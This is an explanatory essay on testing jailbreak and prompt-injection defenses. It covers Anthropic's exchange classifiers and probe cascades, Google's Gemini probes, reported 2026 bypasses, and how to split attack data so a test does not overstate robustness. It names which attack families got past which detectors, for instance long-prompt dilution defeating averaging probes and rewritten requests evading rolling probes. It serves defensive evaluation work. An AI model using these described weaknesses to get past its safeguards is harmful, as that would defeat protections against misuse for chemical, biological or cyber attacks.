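Anthropic's later tests broke a system of the 2025 type. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that the system was vulnerable partly because its output classifier evaluated answers without the questions that had led to them. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation.

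This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the team looked for savings. In the final system, a linear probe reads the protected model's activations on all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a fine-tuned language model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe adds almost nothing to the cost, because the protected model computes its activations anyway.

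The table compares four versions. Testers now had eight questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six of them answered in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost relative to the first system | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
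| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it looks. The first system had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none. The final system's single high-risk vulnerability is somewhat stronger evidence, since the first system's rate would produce one or none only about 12% of the time.

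These calculations treat all queries as equally productive, which they weren't. In the last two rounds, testers received sample questions with grading criteria, and the top reward rose to $35,000. If these changes made their attacks better, the final system did better than it appears from the counts. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of such testing.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding none in a bounty program therefore doesn't show that none exist. Cunningham and colleagues mention the outside testers' result in a footnote and don't report a similar one for the final system.

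Some attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the first system, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

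### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind studied a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read users' prompts. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The researchers kept three kinds of attack out of both training and threshold setting: very long prompts, known jailbreak techniques, and requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

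The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with false alarms on long harmless prompts in the last column. The bottom row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify each prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
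| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages a score over every token. If ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 990 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The rolling probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 5 in this example. This reduced misses on long prompts to 3.0% without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

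Here, the researchers knew what would change and could design for it. The other failures were harder to fix. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although its training included such conversations. It also missed more than two-fifths of the rewritten requests. Another design missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

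The rewritten requests were also a fixed set. A model rewrote each one without feedback from the probe, so 42.5% is not the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Google nevertheless put probes of this kind into Gemini. They make economic sense because a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Sending the cases the probe was uncertain about, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

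### Guarded models in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that a bounty program had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours and that outside testing organizations had not found one either. But according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK government's AI institute had made early progress toward one.

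Reports of narrower failures came within days. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher claimed to have bypassed the filters less than 48 hours after launch. Researchers at Amazon found another bypass, and on June 12 their report led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

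Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon bypass as minor. The model had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate one, but several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Access returned on July 1, according to Poireault's article that day, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

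A bypass within three days is consistent with 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, because the two tests set different standards for success. But a headline about universal jailbreaks can leave out a lot. The 99% figure measures protection against an attack that the new classifier was built to stop, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier will stop the next one.

The most useful comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research organization outside the companies. In July, it tested four guarded models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Guarded models released around the same time can therefore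 differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, so a good result for one developer's system doesn't show that another's will hold up.

### What survival can establish

When capable people try hard to break a defense and fail, their failure puts a rough limit on how easy it is to break. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event happens at a constant average rate and does not occur in $T$ hours, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates up to about $3/T$. For the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final system, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 579 hours, which is roughly a week of full-time work for fifteen people.

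Given this result, a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon, but a determined group still might. Even this conclusion assumes that future attackers resemble the testers in skill, tools and motivation. Sharma and colleagues note that their testers were paid as soon as they got answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

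Test results also cover only the attacks that someone tried. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first sending it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. It had never skipped the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute's earlier progress against Fable 5, where the bounty program had found nothing, suggests that its testing can add information.

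Published results also omit failures that people keep secret. Someone who can make more than $35,000 from a working jailbreak has a reason not to report it, and developers decide which reported failures to publish.

A result can also go out of date when the developer changes the defense. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. FAR.AI had published its results nine days earlier, so its finding that Fable 5 held does not automatically apply to the updated biology safeguards.

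### Whether imperfect layers are enough

Developers reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" and relies on several layers, including classifiers, safety training, access controls and later review of usage. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. It also promises to update the classifiers as new attack techniques appear.

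The value of a second layer depends on how often it fails when the first one has failed:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%.

Some evidence suggests that real layers fail on different attacks. On a sample of prompts from the 2025 bounty program, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the other layers had let through. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with a text classifier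 worked better than combining the two text classifiers.

But all these figures come from fixed prompts. An attacker who adapts looks for attacks that every layer misses. The four universal jailbreaks against the first system in Cunningham's comparison got past two classifiers working together. Layers that judge the same conversation can share weaknesses that an average over old attacks doesn't reveal.

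The argument is stronger for layers that don't depend on recognizing the successful attack. If reviewers have a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt, someone who needs 200 attempts has about a 13% chance of escaping notice. A new technique doesn't help if the attempts needed to develop it have already exposed the account. However, an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts. The bounty programs also can't show how well such monitoring works, because the testers had permission to attack.

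Anthropic also argues that many jailbreaks do little harm. Its draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. The scale is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of whether a classifier generalizes, because the same jailbreak's rating can fall simply because competing models improve. To show how well a classifier generalizes, developers would still need to publish how many new attacks got through, including the harmless ones.

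Fast updates are the weaker half of the reply. The rapid-patching experiments showed that they can work well once a developer has an example, but someone has to report the attack and the developer has to act. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on December 5 that a researcher who described several bypasses to Anthropic in July says they still work and the company has not replied. This is one person's account. In the Amazon case, Anthropic responded quickly, but the repair took more than two weeks, during which the model was offline for everyone. If a developer keeps its model running during a repair, attackers can keep using the new attack.

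## How to split attacks so that a test does not overstate robustness

A test overstates robustness when something it treats as new was already used to train the defense or seen by the people tuning it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on language models in computer security and found data leakage, an overlap between training and test data, in 57% of the papers. In one experiment on finding software vulnerabilities, adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Attack data can leak in several ways, and splitting the data at random does not prevent any of them.

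### Near-duplicate prompts and shared templates

The easiest leak to find is a test prompt that is almost a copy of a training prompt. To find these, researchers usually cut each prompt into short overlapping pieces, such as runs of five characters. They then divide the number of pieces two prompts share by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined, which gives their Jaccard similarity. If two prompts contain 100 distinct pieces between them and share 85, their similarity is 0.85.

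In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) grouped near-copies, defined as prompts with a similarity of at least 0.8, and kept each group on one side of every split. This reduced 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups. Their conclusions still held, but one result lost statistical significance. The effect of removing one component of a security gateway had a p-value of 0.018 in an ordinary test, but 0.09 in a test that counted groups instead of prompts, above the usual limit of 0.05.

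To measure how much near-copies inflate a score, a developer can run the same cross-validation twice, once splitting individual prompts at random and once keeping each group of near-copies together. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) call the difference in F1 a leakage premium in *Gate AI*, a report on their own company's detector. They note that the premium is meaningless if the search for near-copies found none. The search should also include harmless prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in his collection were exact copies shared between datasets, and all of these copies were harmless.

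A similarity search can miss two prompts built on the same template. If the template contributes 40 pieces and each inserted request adds 100 of its own, the prompts share 40 of 240 distinct pieces, a similarity of 0.17. The developer therefore has to record which template each prompt uses and keep all prompts from the same template on the same side of the split between training and test data. Counted by template, the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts that Piet and colleagues collected are only 76 separate items.

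The inserted requests can also leak from training into the test, so a strict test uses only prompts whose template and request are both new. For example, 50 templates combined with 100 requests give 5,000 prompts. Holding out 10 templates and 20 requests leaves 3,200 prompts for training and 200 for testing. The developer has to set aside the other 1,600 because they mix a known part with a new one.

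Attacks can also aim for the same answer. GCG and several other methods search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shared target phrases explain why R2D2's protection extended to AutoDAN, which aims for the same phrases as the training attacks, but much less to PAIR, which relies on them less. Test attacks should therefore aim for different phrases from those used in training.

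### Shared datasets

Even after copied attacks are removed, a test can still overstate robustness if its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors and searched the training data of two for text from the tests. PIGuard, an open detector, had trained on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code.

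At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA's official test half but only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. The BIPIA test was clean by the usual standard, because none of its attacks appeared in PIGuard's training data. However, BIPIA's two halves place their different attack texts in the same kinds of documents.

Training on the attack text without its surroundings did not help PIGuard detect the attacks. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in the data that tools return in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the prompts containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. The comparison is rough with so few new attacks, but it suggests that a search for copied attack text can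 miss the leak that matters most, which is of the text surrounding the attacks.

To check for this leak, a developer can train a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, as Fomin did, and run it separately on malicious and harmless prompts. If it succeeds within each class, the detector could be using the source to classify prompts. Goehausen and Sousa use a similar classifier, trained to distinguish training prompts from test prompts, and treat an AUC near 0.5 as a pass. That target is right for a random split, but in a test of new attacks, the same result would be a sign that the test data resemble the training data too closely.

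Evaluators should hold out several whole datasets, including the sources of harmless prompts. Liu found that the detector Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but 15.2% of those in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%, respectively. Anyone who tested on only one of these benchmarks would have picked the wrong detector for the other.

Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well detector rankings carried over between benchmarks. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. With detectors ranked by the share of attacks they caught, τ was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. With detectors ranked by false positive rate, τ was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so false alarms were more predictable than misses from one to the other.

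### Families defined too narrowly

If a developer counts two versions of one technique as separate families, leaving one out of training tests very little, because the defense still trains on the other. But researchers don't agree on what the families are. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven types, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) uses three categories, one with three subcategories.

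These systems classify some attacks differently. Xu and colleagues put DAN, a persona jailbreak, and ReNeLLM, which places a request inside another task, in the same type because both rely on a human-designed strategy. Luo and Han separate them because a language model writes the ReNeLLM prompts. Luo and Han also group FlipAttack and MultiJail, which uses other languages, as disguises, while Xu and colleagues separate those two.

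Splitting attacks by family is hard partly because some labels describe how an attack works and others describe how someone produced it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) keeps these apart, with seven families for the mechanism and a separate label for automatically generated attacks. Many attacks also combine techniques. Xu and colleagues and the MLCommons benchmark both assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, which makes counting easier but can leave a held-out technique in the training data. For example, a role-play prompt in encoded text might be labeled as role-play, so it would stay in the training data when the developer holds out the encoding family.

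Labeling every technique that a prompt uses is safer than labeling only the main one. To test on encoding, the developer would remove every prompt with that label from training, even if encoding is not its main technique. Prompts that combine a held-out technique with a familiar one should have their own line in the results, because the detector may be catching the familiar part.

A more practical rule is to choose two taxonomies before seeing any results, run the test under both and report the lower score first. Merging all attacks that at least one taxonomy groups together would go too far, because Xu's and Luo's taxonomies combined would put role-play, fluent rewriting, code and foreign-language attacks into one very large family.

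### Tuning on the test attacks

Developers can also fit a defense to the test attacks when they choose its settings. If they try 20 settings and keep the one that does best on the held-out attack family, they have used that family to build the defense, even though the training data contained no prompts from it.

Researchers in image recognition have studied this problem for longer. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on images from new sources, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. Once they tuned all the methods carefully and in the same way, ordinary training did as well as the methods designed to handle new sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning on the test source a valid way to benchmark. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021),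 most of the gains that special methods had shown on one dataset vanished when the methods were not tuned on the test source.

Researchers can estimate this leak by choosing the settings once on the test source and once on held-back data from the training sources, then comparing test accuracy. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the difference as possible leakage and recommends using several test sources, since it is harder to fit settings to all of them at once.

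Nested selection prevents the leak. It tunes the defense on families that are neither trained nor tested on:

1. Set one family aside for the final test.
2. For each candidate setting, train on all but one of the remaining families and score the defense on the one left out. Repeat this for each remaining family.
3. Choose the setting with the best average score and retrain on all the remaining families.
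4. Test once on the family set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each family as the final test.

With $k$ families and $m$ settings, this takes $k(k-1)m+k$ training runs, or 405 for five families and 20 settings. Using only one validation family in each round reduces this to 100 runs, or 105 with the retraining in step 3. *OoD-Bench* (2021) uses this kind of validation for images, partly to save computation and partly because leaving out another source removes too much training data when there are only a few sources. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that the result can depend heavily on which source is used for validation.

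The threshold should also be set on harmless prompts that are in neither the training set nor the test set. In Fomin's tests on left-out datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A developer who picks the best one for each test reports results that no operator could achieve. Liu set the threshold on the same harmless prompts used in the test and acknowledges that this favors the detectors.

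### A base model that already knows the attack

Most defenses start from a model trained on much of the public internet, possibly including papers about the held-out attack. Leaving the attack out of the defense's own training does not undo that exposure. The test then overstates robustness to future attacks, because no existing model can have been trained on papers about them.

The best way to check that a model has not memorized the test attacks is to compare the end date of its training data with the date the attacks were published. One of the language models that Liu used to judge tool outputs had training data ending in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo appeared. It caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections, which it cannot have memorized. This check cannot rule out memorization when older attacks are tested on many current models, because the models are newer than the attacks.

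Developers can also write new prompts and compare a model's results on them with its results on public prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this with several guardrail models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but scored 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, while the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 points. The study suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts. But the intent was also better hidden in the new prompts, so they may simply have been harder.

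Removing contaminated prompts can leave a score just as hard to interpret. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) removed one contaminated category from a test of its own guardrail, and the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. The paper notes that this also removed a whole attack family from the test. The guardrail had caught 99.6% of that family, so the average would have fallen even if none of the prompts had leaked.

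MLCommons keeps its benchmark's attacks secret to prevent contamination. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) instead automates benchmark creation, so that researchers can replace a benchmark when it leaks. The method generates attacks with four small models and tests them on 13 others, so the attacks aren't tailored to the models under test. However, it starts from published attack methods, so each new edition contains new wording but not necessarily new families of attack.

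### What each split supports

The table compares the four common splits, assuming that the developer has closed the other leaks as far as possible.

| Split | What test attacks can share with training | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Templates, datasets and families | The defense works on more of the same data | No test of new attacks |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Families | The defense works on a new collection of known kinds of attack | Datasets made in similar ways make the test too easy |
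| Leave-one-family-out | Datasets and writing style | The defense works on a technique missing from its training | Depends on how broad the families are |
| Time split | Anything that people reuse | The defense would have worked in that period | Old exploits recur, and the period may contain few new ones |

A random split is still useful for finding programming errors and as the baseline for measuring the generalization gap. A developer choosing among released detectors needs at least a leave-one-dataset-out test, and one who wants to know how a detector handles new techniques needs to leave out whole attack families. A developer can combine the two by removing a family from all the training data and testing on a dataset that was also left out of training. In Fomin's data, leaving out whole categories lowered AUC by 2.8 points more than leaving out single datasets.

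In a time split, the date limit should apply to everything the defense has learned from, including the base model's pretraining data and the examples used to set thresholds. Many published time splits apply it only to the defense's own training data.

### One detector, three scores

Suppose a developer has 1,000 attack prompts, 200 from each of five families, and a detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The developer first splits the attack prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part once, then leaves out each family in turn. The results are invented.

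| Family | Caught, random split | Caught, family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 199 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Role-play | 198 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Other languages | 196 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Encoded text | 195 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Fluent rewriting | 182 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| All five | 97% | 70% |

The developer could accurately report 97% from the random split, 70% as the average over left-out families, or 25% for the worst family. The 97% estimates performance on more attacks of the kinds used in training, and the 70% estimates performance on a new family of typical difficulty. The 25% is the most relevant figure when an attacker can choose among the five families, because that attacker would use fluent rewriting and get through three times out of four.

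The average also depends on whether the developer weights families or prompts equally. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51% of the attack dialogues. If half of the 1,000 prompts were role-play and the other families shared the rest equally, the detector would catch 77.5% of all prompts without performing any better on any family. The average of the five family scores would still be 70%.

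### Families are the sample

Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together, so the 1,000 prompts are not independent. The usual formula assumes they are, and its 95% confidence interval around the 70% is too narrow, from 67% to 73%. If the developer treats the five family scores as the data, the interval runs from about 35% to more than 100%. It extends past the highest possible score because five families provide little information about a sixth.

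Even a perfect result on a few families is weak evidence. Suppose a share $q$ of all attack families would break the defense, with "break" defined in advance as, say, a success rate above 10%. The chance that none of $n$ independent families breaks it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 45% for 5 attack families, 26% for 10 and 9.5% for 30, and it first drops below 5% at 59. The formula does not include the number of prompts, because adding prompts only makes it clearer whether a given family breaks the defense. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect more families before collecting more prompts per family.

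The bound also gives evaluators a reason to define families narrowly, because counting more families lowers it. If a defense withstood everything in the MLCommons benchmark, counting its four families would give a bound of 53%, and counting its seventeen mechanisms would give 16%. The smaller figure is justified only if the mechanisms are independent, which is doubtful for mechanisms in the same family. Luo and Han's list of attacks, for example, includes GCG, AmpleGCG and I-GCG, which should not count as three independent chances to break a defense.

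Even with independent families, the formula is valid only if the tested families are a random sample from the same population as future ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state a similar assumption for leave-one-out tuning, that old and new sources come from one wider distribution. But future attacks won't be a random sample, because attackers keep the attacks that work. A clean result therefore supports the bound only for attacks like the known ones, and the share of future attacks that succeed could be far higher.

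### What to report

For a detector, the main result should be the share of attacks caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, measured on the kind of text the detector will screen. Results on ordinary text can mislead. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the harmless web pages in Liu's test but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench.

The disruption to users also depends on how often the detector runs. An agent may read many tool outputs during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a task with 20 harmless outputs would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Evaluations should therefore report the share of tasks stopped alongside the false positive rate.

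The harmless prompts should include look-alikes for every held-out attack family. An encoding attack, for example, needs harmless encoded text, because Akhi's detector learned to flag nearly all such text. Beyer and colleagues say the prompts should also be clearly harmless, like a question about how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. Some large collections contain requests that a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse, so refusing them is not always an error.

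Evaluations should report results for each attack family as well as the average. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA injections that change how a model answers the user's question, but only 16% of one kind of attack on code, which is the figure an operator running a coding agent needs.

When a test measures whether a model refuses, the result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Luo and Han repeated plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, against Vicuna, an older open model. It complied at least once with 58% of them in 5 attempts, 83% in 15 and 98% in 80. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose only from 5% to 9% between 5 and 80 attempts. A report should give the success rate for one attempt and for a fixed larger number, and compare each attack with plain requests repeated equally often. Testers should also use the random sampling that users get.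 Beyer and colleagues criticize the common practice of always taking the model's most likely next token, which can make a model look safer than it is.

The judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful answers, and its errors are independent, 80 refused attempts per request would produce at least one false success for 55% of requests. Judges can also be biased toward particular attacks or defenses. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that the two judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models.

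They recommend using more than one judge and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defense. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that JADES agreed with people best overall, followed by StrongReject and HarmBench's judge. If the test measures a generalization gap, people should check answers from both familiar and held-out attack families.

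### Objections to strict splits

Strict splits can take a lot of compute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their comparison. Fomin's probe takes minutes to retrain, but adversarial training of a large model may take too much compute to repeat with each attack family left out. Generating the attacks takes compute too, since GCG with its usual settings runs the model about 256,000 times for each prompt, and a changed model needs new attacks. A developer who can't retrain for every family can do so for just two or three very different ones. This gives a loose bound, but it can still expose a serious weakness. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that a small test is enough when the effect is large.

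Leaving out an attack family can also understate robustness, because the defense that a company releases will have trained on every known family. Many later attacks are variants of known ones, and a few examples can repair a detector quickly, as Akhi and Peng both found. These are good reasons to report the random-split score as well. The left-out score is still the better estimate of how the defense will perform before the developer has any example of a new technique, when it depends entirely on generalization.

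The most serious objection to strict splits is that even the strictest uses fixed attacks and can miss what an adaptive attacker would find. Liu calls the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* upper bounds for this reason. A defense that passes a strict split therefore still needs an adaptive test, but the split helps developers decide which defenses are worth the expense of one. If a detector misses three-quarters of the attacks in a family published years ago, the developer doesn't need to hire red-teamers to learn that it generalizes poorly.

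### Checklist

1. Group near-copies, templates and repeated requests, and keep each group on one side of the split.
2. Hold out whole datasets, including sources of harmless prompts.
3. Define the families before testing, label every technique in each prompt, and repeat the test under a second taxonomy.
4. Choose settings and thresholds on data that are in neither the training set nor the final test.
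5. Compare the base model's training cutoff with the date of each attack, and add newly written attacks.
6. Report the random-split score, the average over left-out families and the worst family.
7. State how many independent families the test contains and the bound that follows from that number.
8. For detectors, fix a low false positive rate and include harmless look-alikes. For models that refuse, fix the number of attempts and have people check the judge.
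9. Give any defense that passes to attackers who can adapt to it.
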